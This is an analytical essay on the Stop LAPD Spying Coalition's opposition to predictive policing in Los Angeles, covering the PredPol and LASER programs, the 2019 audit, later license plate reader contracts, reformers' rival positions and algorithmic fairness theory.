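In March 2020, six weeks before LAPD dropped PredPol, the coalition and Free Radicals, an activist group founded by former science students, published *Algorithmic Ecology*. The diagram maps the institutions, interests and ideas around an algorithm. In Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines*, the diagram's makers list the questions they want people to ask: who created the algorithm, who wrote the code, who benefits, what human logic it uses and what ideologies it upholds.

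The coalition had already answered most of these questions for PredPol in the 2016 letter. PredPol's founders included professors at UCLA and Santa Clara University, so the people researching the method also had a financial interest in it. The coalition traces the software to programs for tracking insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the mathematics came from earthquake studies. The company, police departments, and the state and federal agencies that give grants all pay for the software or profit from it.

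Further out are the ideas. The coalition names three theories of crime that it thinks predictive policing relies on or implies:

- Routine activities theory explains crime by the everyday encounters that bring offenders and victims together.
- Rational choice theory treats offenders as people who weigh risks against rewards.
- Control theory calls on the state to make crime cost more than it pays.

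The coalition objects that these theories neglect why crime is related to class and race, and that control theory overlooks corporate crime.

In the 2020 letter, Khan describes LAPD hot spots from 2015 and 2018 that lined the borders of Skid Row, with none inside, and calls the result a quarantine. The feedback loop doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should have put hot spots inside such a heavily policed district. Khan does not name the program that produced them. If it was PredPol, its focus on car crime might explain the gap, since a district with many homeless residents probably has fewer cars to steal. Someone using the diagram would ask who gains from heavy policing at the district's edge. That is worth asking, but finding someone who gains would not prove that their interests shaped the map.

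In Oulmane's interview, *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, Alexis Takahashi of Free Radicals argues that police can use technology punitively for as long as policing exists. This suggests that if LAPD drops one program but everything around it stays in place, another will follow.

### Surveillance bureaucracy and the 2019 review

The coalition uses the term "surveillance bureaucracy" for the oversight bodies, use policies and audits that it says legitimize surveillance. Police usually start by publishing some information about a tool. The public comments, an official body may vote, and police can then claim that the community approved. Under New York City's POST Act of 2020, the police department writes its own policy for each technology and posts it for 45 days of comment. The department must consider the comments but doesn't have to act on them.

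The coalition thinks public hearings and votes would be no better, because police would still set the agenda. It does support outright bans, such as a ban on police use of face surveillance.

In *Fuck the Police, Trust the People*, the coalition claims that decades of oversight and disclosure rules have not made police or prisons any less powerful. LASER is at least a small counterexample. In May 2018 the coalition itself asked for an audit of both LAPD programs, and Khan wanted the department to tell people they were on the list so that they could contest it. The Inspector General's review, published in March 2019, was damaging:

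- Scores in the database ran from 0 to 101, and about 59 percent of people had 25 points or fewer. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime and about half had no gun arrest. Three of the eight areas visited had listed people with only property arrests.
- Officers failed to find the person in about 70 percent of their attempts to make contact. The Inspector General connected one complaint and one lower-level use of force to the list, but could not tell whether LASER had prompted about half of the recorded activity.
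- Empty parked police cars supplied 51 percent of the hours that LAPD counted as police presence in LASER zones in 2018. Three of the zones included police buildings.
- Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent outside them. The Inspector General cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures.

LASER ended the next month, although the Inspector General had not recommended ending it. The Inspector General had recommended written rules, training, independent evaluations, and a way for people to learn that they were on the list and appeal. LAPD was already working on a narrower version of LASER.

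The audit's recommendations fit the coalition's theory, since they would have produced a better-run LASER with official approval. But the audit's findings also gave opponents new evidence and the police chief a reason to end the program, which does not fit the theory. The coalition might answer that it never treated the commission as a partner. In *Data-Driven Policing*, it describes using commission meetings for protest and political education. The audit may have failed to keep the program going because it came out in the middle of a campaign to shut LASER down.

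### What replaced the two programs

In April 2020, LAPD dropped PredPol and announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. That July, Khan argued in a letter that the framework continued the old approach under new names.

| | Before | New framework, by Khan's account | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | LASER's points and lists of twelve | "Offender-based programs" for people on parole or probation, or with warrants or past convictions | The points and lists ended, but police still singled out people with records |
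| Places | Hot spots, including LASER zones | "Micro geographic locations" | Mainly the name |
| Computer forecasts | PredPol's daily boxes | No PredPol boxes | This use of the software ended |
| Data centers | One in each of the department's bureaus | Those centers, plus one in each area | The network grew |

Khan also checked the research behind the new framework. LAPD's handbook cited a Justice Department report to support targeted supervision, but Khan found that the report only gave rearrest rates and did not test whether targeting people reduced crime. The "recent" studies of small locations dated from 2011 or earlier.

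The prediction that something would follow was right, and "micro geographic locations" seems to be little more than a new name. But Khan gives no evidence that the points, the lists of twelve or the twice-daily forecasts continued. Ending them mattered to anyone who had been on a list, even though the department kept directing police to chosen places and people.

PredPol's own change was more cosmetic. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021, according to The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". LAPD had already stopped using the software, so the new name did not affect patrols in Los Angeles.

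### License plate readers in 2026

A newer dispute over license plate readers further supports the coalition's view of audits. These cameras record the time and location of each passing plate and alert officers when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles, but they do not forecast crime.

On July 10, 2026, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, recommended that LAPD suspend new license plate cameras and contracts until the public had a chance to comment. In two months of 2025, alerts in patrol cars had led to 337 recoveries of stolen vehicles and 74 arrests, but another 161 alerts concerned cars that turned out not to be stolen. An agreement with one supplier, Flock Safety, allowed the company to use the data for any purpose. In 2020, California's state auditor had told LAPD to put safeguards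 into its contracts, but they were still missing six years later, so the audit had apparently achieved little without pressure behind it.

The day after the Inspector General's report, LAPD let its agreement with Flock expire and suspended its 138 Flock cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The cameras were about 7 percent of the department's plate readers. Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now* mainly credits the coalition for the suspension, though several other cities had already canceled Flock contracts over data sharing. Within days, LAPD was negotiating new terms with the company, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

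In September the Police Commission approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with another supplier, Axon. It covers more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers, as well as body cameras, Tasers and software that drafts police reports, according to *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026). About 1,500 patrol cars already had Axon readers. LAPD officials said that the contract would be the template for all plate-reader suppliers and that they had strengthened the privacy rules. The coalition's theory predicts that an audit will find faults, the department will improve its rules and the surveillance will continue, as happened here. But Axon's previous contract was due to expire in July, so the city might have signed a new one even without the audit, perhaps on worse terms.

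The commission also approved a free three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights, with 30 cameras according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). A city council committee recommended vetoing the trial. On October 27 the full council voted 9 to 6 for the veto, one vote short of the ten it needed, so the trial went ahead, as Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*.

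## How do reformers answer, and whom has the coalition influenced?

People object to the same police technology for different reasons and want different things done about it, so the nine council members could vote against the streetlight cameras in October 2026 without agreeing with the coalition about anything else. In the argument over predictive policing, some people want to repair the models, some would permit them under rules and audits, and others would ban them but keep the police. The coalition would abolish policing altogether.

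### Repair it or regulate it

Ensign and colleagues tried to repair predictive policing by keeping PredPol's model and deleting some of the crimes that patrols discovered. The best reason for repair is that people make many of the same mistakes as software and are harder to correct. A Chicago researcher interviewed for *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) said that people tend to give an old criminal record too much weight, but a programmer can make a model give it less weight as it ages. LAPD did something similar when it changed LASER's scoring in 2017, but the new rule still counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

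Liberty, a British civil liberties group, would permit police AI under strict conditions. In its 2026 petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the group asks the government to require independent tests before police use a system on the public, and to ban any system that proves unsafe or discriminatory. Police would have to keep a traceable record of how a system reached its result and tell the people affected, and an independent regulator would enforce the rules. LASER would not have met these conditions, because it left "quality" contacts undefined and kept its list secret. Such rules are attractive because they can stop a bad program without requiring agreement on whether policing does more good than harm.

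Jillian Snider's July 2026 review for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, is more favorable to the technology. Snider puts predictive policing in an "adopt with caution" category and treats biased data as a reason to audit the technology rather than abandon it. She prefers risk terrain modeling, which scores places by features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. The method is open to inspection, and Snider reports that crime fell in several cities that acted on its maps.

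The evidence for other kinds of forecasting is much thinner. Snider reports that a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, of a model the police had built themselves found no meaningful drop in property crime. Of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none matched a reported crime. Snider also concedes that it is hard to tell what an algorithm adds to a well-drawn map of past crimes. A department that required the independent proof she demands would probably buy very few commercial products, so her policy could work much like a ban until there is better evidence.

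*AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) starts from a problem in New York, where reforms give overworked staff more to check and the city cannot afford to hire enough people. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York Police Department (NYPD), thinks technology can make policing, prosecutions and jails fairer. For example, software that helped a monitor read police stop records would not need to forecast crime, so most of the objections to PredPol would not apply. By the coalition's reasoning, the software would still be a mistake because it would make police oversight look more credible.

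### Ban it or abolish the police

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as estimating how likely individuals or groups are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover simple scoring rules as well as AI, even where a person makes the final decision, according to its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026).

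Amnesty's best argument is that nobody can observe a person's risk of committing a crime, so the people who build these systems use a substitute, such as rearrest in place of reoffending. Rearrest depends partly on what police do, so any bias in policing carries over into the score. Amnesty thinks that good enough data "does not and will never exist". The research on Oakland and Bogotá did not establish a claim that strong, since surveys there revealed at least some of the crime missing from police records.

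The measurement argument works best against lists of people. Amnesty's ban would clearly cover LASER's points, but it might not cover PredPol's boxes, because they scored places. The European Union's AI Act seems to leave the same gap, since it bans crime forecasts that profile individuals. A memo from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) would close the gap by recommending that no law enforcement agency use predictive policing tools for places or people.

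Amnesty accepts that reducing crime can be a legitimate reason for using such systems, and its proposed ban would leave police patrols in place. The coalition also supports bans, but only as a step. In *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, Khan and Pete White, the founder of the Los Angeles Community Action Network, argue for going further. They point out that most white Americans once approved of segregation, which did not make it just. This is their strongest argument because it would apply even if police held completely fair hearings and won the vote.

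Khan and White also doubt that the hearings are fair. They report that over 98 percent of people who commented on an LAPD facial recognition proposal opposed it, and that the department adopted it anyway. This suggests that the comments had little effect on the decision, although people who comment are not a representative sample of the city.

Their argument is harder to defend where residents of heavily policed neighborhoods want more police. A community worker told Ziosi and Pruss that many older Black residents ask for more police because they don't know of any alternative. That may be true, but those residents would reasonably want to see an alternative work before giving up the police.

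### How the same evidence led to different conclusions

Evidence of bias does not lead people to any one of these positions. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about policing and a crime prediction algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police department had adopted the algorithm. Its developers found that when crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, police made more arrests there, and that in poorer neighborhoods arrests fell although crime did not. The developers suggested sending patrols where the need was greater.

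Some of the researchers and officers agreed that the answer was to distribute patrols better. One officer denied any bias, arguing that the victims of crime came from the same racial groups as the people police were watching. Some members of community organizations rejected the tool, saying its data came from a racist system, and wanted to talk about segregation and poverty instead of patrols. One research group had worked with victims of police violence to build a program that predicts police misconduct from residents' complaints. Even the developer whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed did not want police to use the tool directly to decide where to patrol.

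The study had only 18 participants, and just eight had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, so it cannot show how common each reaction is. But it helps explain why so many readers could accept Lum and Isaac's argument that police records are biased without becoming abolitionists.

### The coalition's charges against reformers

The coalition accuses several well-known reformers of helping the police. It makes its fullest case against the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University (NYU) School of Law that the law professor Barry Friedman founded in 2015. The Policing Project supports regulated police use of AI. Its *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* (2024) calls for monitored pilots before large deployments and for telling criminal defendants when police used AI in their cases.

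The coalition's 2021 essay *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform* lists Microsoft, Amazon, ShotSpotter, Mark43 and Axon among the Policing Project's funders. All five sell technology to police. LAPD hired the Policing Project in 2017 to help with its body camera policy, and later paid Axon more than $36 million for cameras and data services. The coalition also says Friedman met LAPD in 2020 and offered to help police overcome "negative perceptions of tech".

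The Policing Project discloses its corporate funders. In a 2020 announcement, it thanked Amazon Web Services, Mark43, Microsoft and ShotSpotter for their support. In *Our Partners & Funders*, it says that it accepts all funding "without any promises or expectations" about its results. Its 2025 list still includes Microsoft and Mark43 but not Amazon Web Services or ShotSpotter. The coalition says that the Policing Project wrote the LAPD's camera policy, while the Policing Project says that it collected residents' views on it.

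NYU law students, with the coalition's support, demanded that the Policing Project refuse money from police agencies and from companies that profit from police violence and surveillance. In an email quoted in The Nation's *The NYU Policing Project's Dirty Money Dilemma*, Friedman replied that the Policing Project's audit of Baltimore's surveillance plane had helped persuade federal courts that the flights were unconstitutional, and that the project had sued Oregon over an intelligence center that spied on protesters. Friedman called the charge of being pro-surveillance "wrong and hurtful" and, in a separate comment, asked people to judge the work on its merits. The coalition answered that the email had not addressed ShotSpotter or Axon.

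The work with those two companies has a mixed record. The Policing Project staffed Axon's ethics board, which concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. In this case the advice went against a product that the funder might have sold, and the Policing Project reports that Axon agreed to leave face recognition out.

ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire, adopted nearly all the recommendations of a 2019 privacy audit, according to the Policing Project. A main recommendation was not to share the microphones' exact locations. But the Legal Aid Society's *Documents Reveal that NYPD is More Intimately Involved in Placement of ShotSpotter* (2022) describes emails showing that New York police knew the exact locations and were closely involved in choosing them, so the safeguard does not seem to have worked, at least in New York.

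The coalition also says that ShotSpotter sponsored a favorable Policing Project study of its product. According to a note in the Policing Project's audit (2020), a foundation supported a cost-benefit study of ShotSpotter, apparently the same one. But the company had been giving the Policing Project unrestricted money since 2018, which is a good reason to check the study but does not make it wrong. Chicago's inspector general found that ShotSpotter alerts rarely led police to evidence of a gun crime, which is a better reason to doubt the study.

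The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition criticizes Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who writes about police technology, over emails rather than money. It quotes messages that Ferguson sent in 2019, a month after LASER ended. In one, Ferguson proposed a "predictive policing 2.0" to an LAPD deputy chief, with more emphasis on police accountability. In another, Ferguson told a software company's product manager that the new product need not work any differently and would be "just pitched differently".

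Ferguson does not seem to have replied publicly. The proposal fits Ferguson's published approach, since *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017) pairs each weakness of the technology with a possible response. Ferguson warned in later slides, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that if a risk score counts arrests, police can change a person's "risk" regardless of what that person does. The coalition makes much the same complaint about LASER.

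Records made for directing police can also show what police do, if someone outside the department gets to see them. The Inspector General, for example, used location data to check how long officers stayed in PredPol boxes. So the underlying idea is sound, but a new sales pitch alone would change nothing for the people police stop, and PredPol's change of name gives the coalition reason to be suspicious.

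The coalition complains that the Vera Institute of Justice, a national reform group, promoted LASER as a model for other cities and that LAPD then used the endorsement to defend the program. Vera does not seem to have answered either. After the Inspector General's review, the endorsement looks like a mistake. The reform groups have close ties. Vera's president became chair of the Policing Project's advisory board in 2021 (Policing Project, 2021), and Microsoft's *Core Partners* (2026) lists both organizations. None of this shows that money influenced Vera's view of LASER.

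Brian Hofer runs the nonprofit Secure Justice and has led campaigns for surveillance laws in almost 100 places, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brian Hofer*. These laws make police disclose a technology so that elected officials can vote on it. The coalition has opposed them since at least 2016, when its *An Appeal to Advocates* criticized one in Santa Clara County. The coalition says Hofer privately told LAPD that no proposal had been "permanently rejected" under such a law, and that LAPD later put his ideas into a request for $213 million in extra funding.

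Hofer does not seem to have answered these charges directly, but has taken police to court. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) targeted the Oakland police and the city attorney's office. In 2024 Secure Justice sued San Francisco over 42 alleged failures to give required notice, according to 48 hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*.

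These lawsuits support both sides, because the laws gave critics something to enforce but police apparently did not follow them willingly. The laws also don't always last. The digital rights group EFF reports that San Diego's city council cut many of its own transparency rules. Hofer's remark about rejections is harder to interpret, because police may withdraw or never submit proposals they expect to be rejected.

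### Who has taken up the coalition's ideas?

The clearest signs of influence are campaigns in which the coalition took part directly. It organized the 2019 letter from 450 academics against PredPol and supported the NYU students. The coalition also says that it and other groups forced the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies to withdraw a proposed surveillance law in Los Angeles in 2017. The coalition and the ACLU of Southern California were on the same side when more than two dozen organizations joined the coalition in rejecting an LAPD plan for an advisory board on technology, though this does not mean that they agreed about abolition.

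Research institutions have also given the coalition a platform. AI Now, an institute that studies the social effects of AI, published the 2021 essay on AI reform. The essay asks why critics of AI so rarely mention that companies selling police technology also fund academic criticism of it. It also objects to researchers who measure the harm from police technology as if some level of racial harm could be acceptable. The Social Science Research Council later published Rahman's essay and an interview with Khan. The institutions did not necessarily accept these arguments, but they put the coalition's views in front of the researchers it was criticizing.

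The 2020 mathematicians' letter is weaker evidence of the coalition's influence. More than 1,400 people signed the letter, which called on colleagues to stop working with police on algorithms. The coalition dates the letter after LAPD dropped PredPol, so the letter cannot have caused that decision. Mara Hvistendahl's *How the LAPD and Palantir use data to justify racist policing* (2021) links the letter to the renewed scrutiny of data-driven policing that followed the killing of George Floyd. The coalition's campaign may have helped make PredPol notorious among mathematicians, but the timing alone cannot show that it did.

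Researchers have also begun to study how organizations abandon algorithms instead of repairing them. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 24 of which ended with an organization abandoning the system. They warn that the organizations may have had undisclosed reasons for doing so, including financial ones. The same caution applies to the coalition's victories in Los Angeles.

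### What fairness theory can express

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2022) cites the coalition but takes its central idea from legal and philosophical work on equality. It starts from a mathematical conflict between two ideas of fairness. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels people high or low risk, and the labels mean the same thing in two groups of 100 people: in each group, police later arrest 60 percent of those labeled high risk and 20 percent of those labeled low risk. If police arrest 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, the numbers must be as follows.

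| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People labeled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk people later arrested | 45 | 15 |
| Low-risk people later arrested | 5 | 15 |
| People not arrested but labeled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The labels are equally reliable for both groups, yet innocent people in the first group are about four times as likely to be mislabeled. Unless the tool is perfect or the groups have the same arrest rate, no adjustment can make both the labels' reliability and the error rates equal across groups. Green proposes reducing the inequalities that make arrest rates differ and the harm that follows from a bad score. Like the coalition, Green thinks a model can look fair and still support an unjust institution. But Green shares the reformers' aim of finding good uses for algorithms in public policy.

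Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, come closer to the coalition's claim that even an accurate forecast can be unfair. Their test is whether a piece of evidence would still predict crime in a similar world without the relevant injustice. If a neighborhood has more crime because of segregation and years of disinvestment, its crime history fails the test because it would lose much of its predictive value in that world. The crime history of a busy train station passes because the station would still attract pickpockets, and a run of break-ins on one block also passes.

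Loi and colleagues say PredPol relies on long-standing clusters of crime, but its formula seems to use recent crimes as well. The background rate μ, which reflects the long-standing clusters, would often fail the test, while the part that adds up recent crimes would probably pass, as the run of break-ins would. Snider's preferred method could also fail in part, even if it is completely open to audit, because bus stops might pass the test and vacant buildings might not.

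Nobody can observe a world without segregation, so people who apply the test have to rely on theories about what causes crime. Loi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think reasonable confidence is enough. When evidence fails the test, they advise more caution about using it to send patrols, rather than a ban, but see a stronger case for using it to provide help, such as street lighting or community mediation.

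The coalition's wish to move surveillance money into housing and youth programs follows a similar logic. The similarity seems coincidental, since the test grew out of philosophical debates about fairness and statistical evidence. Loi and colleagues also find it less unfair to send officers to crimes detected by evenly spread cameras, even if the officers end up in the same neighborhoods, but the coalition opposes police cameras too.
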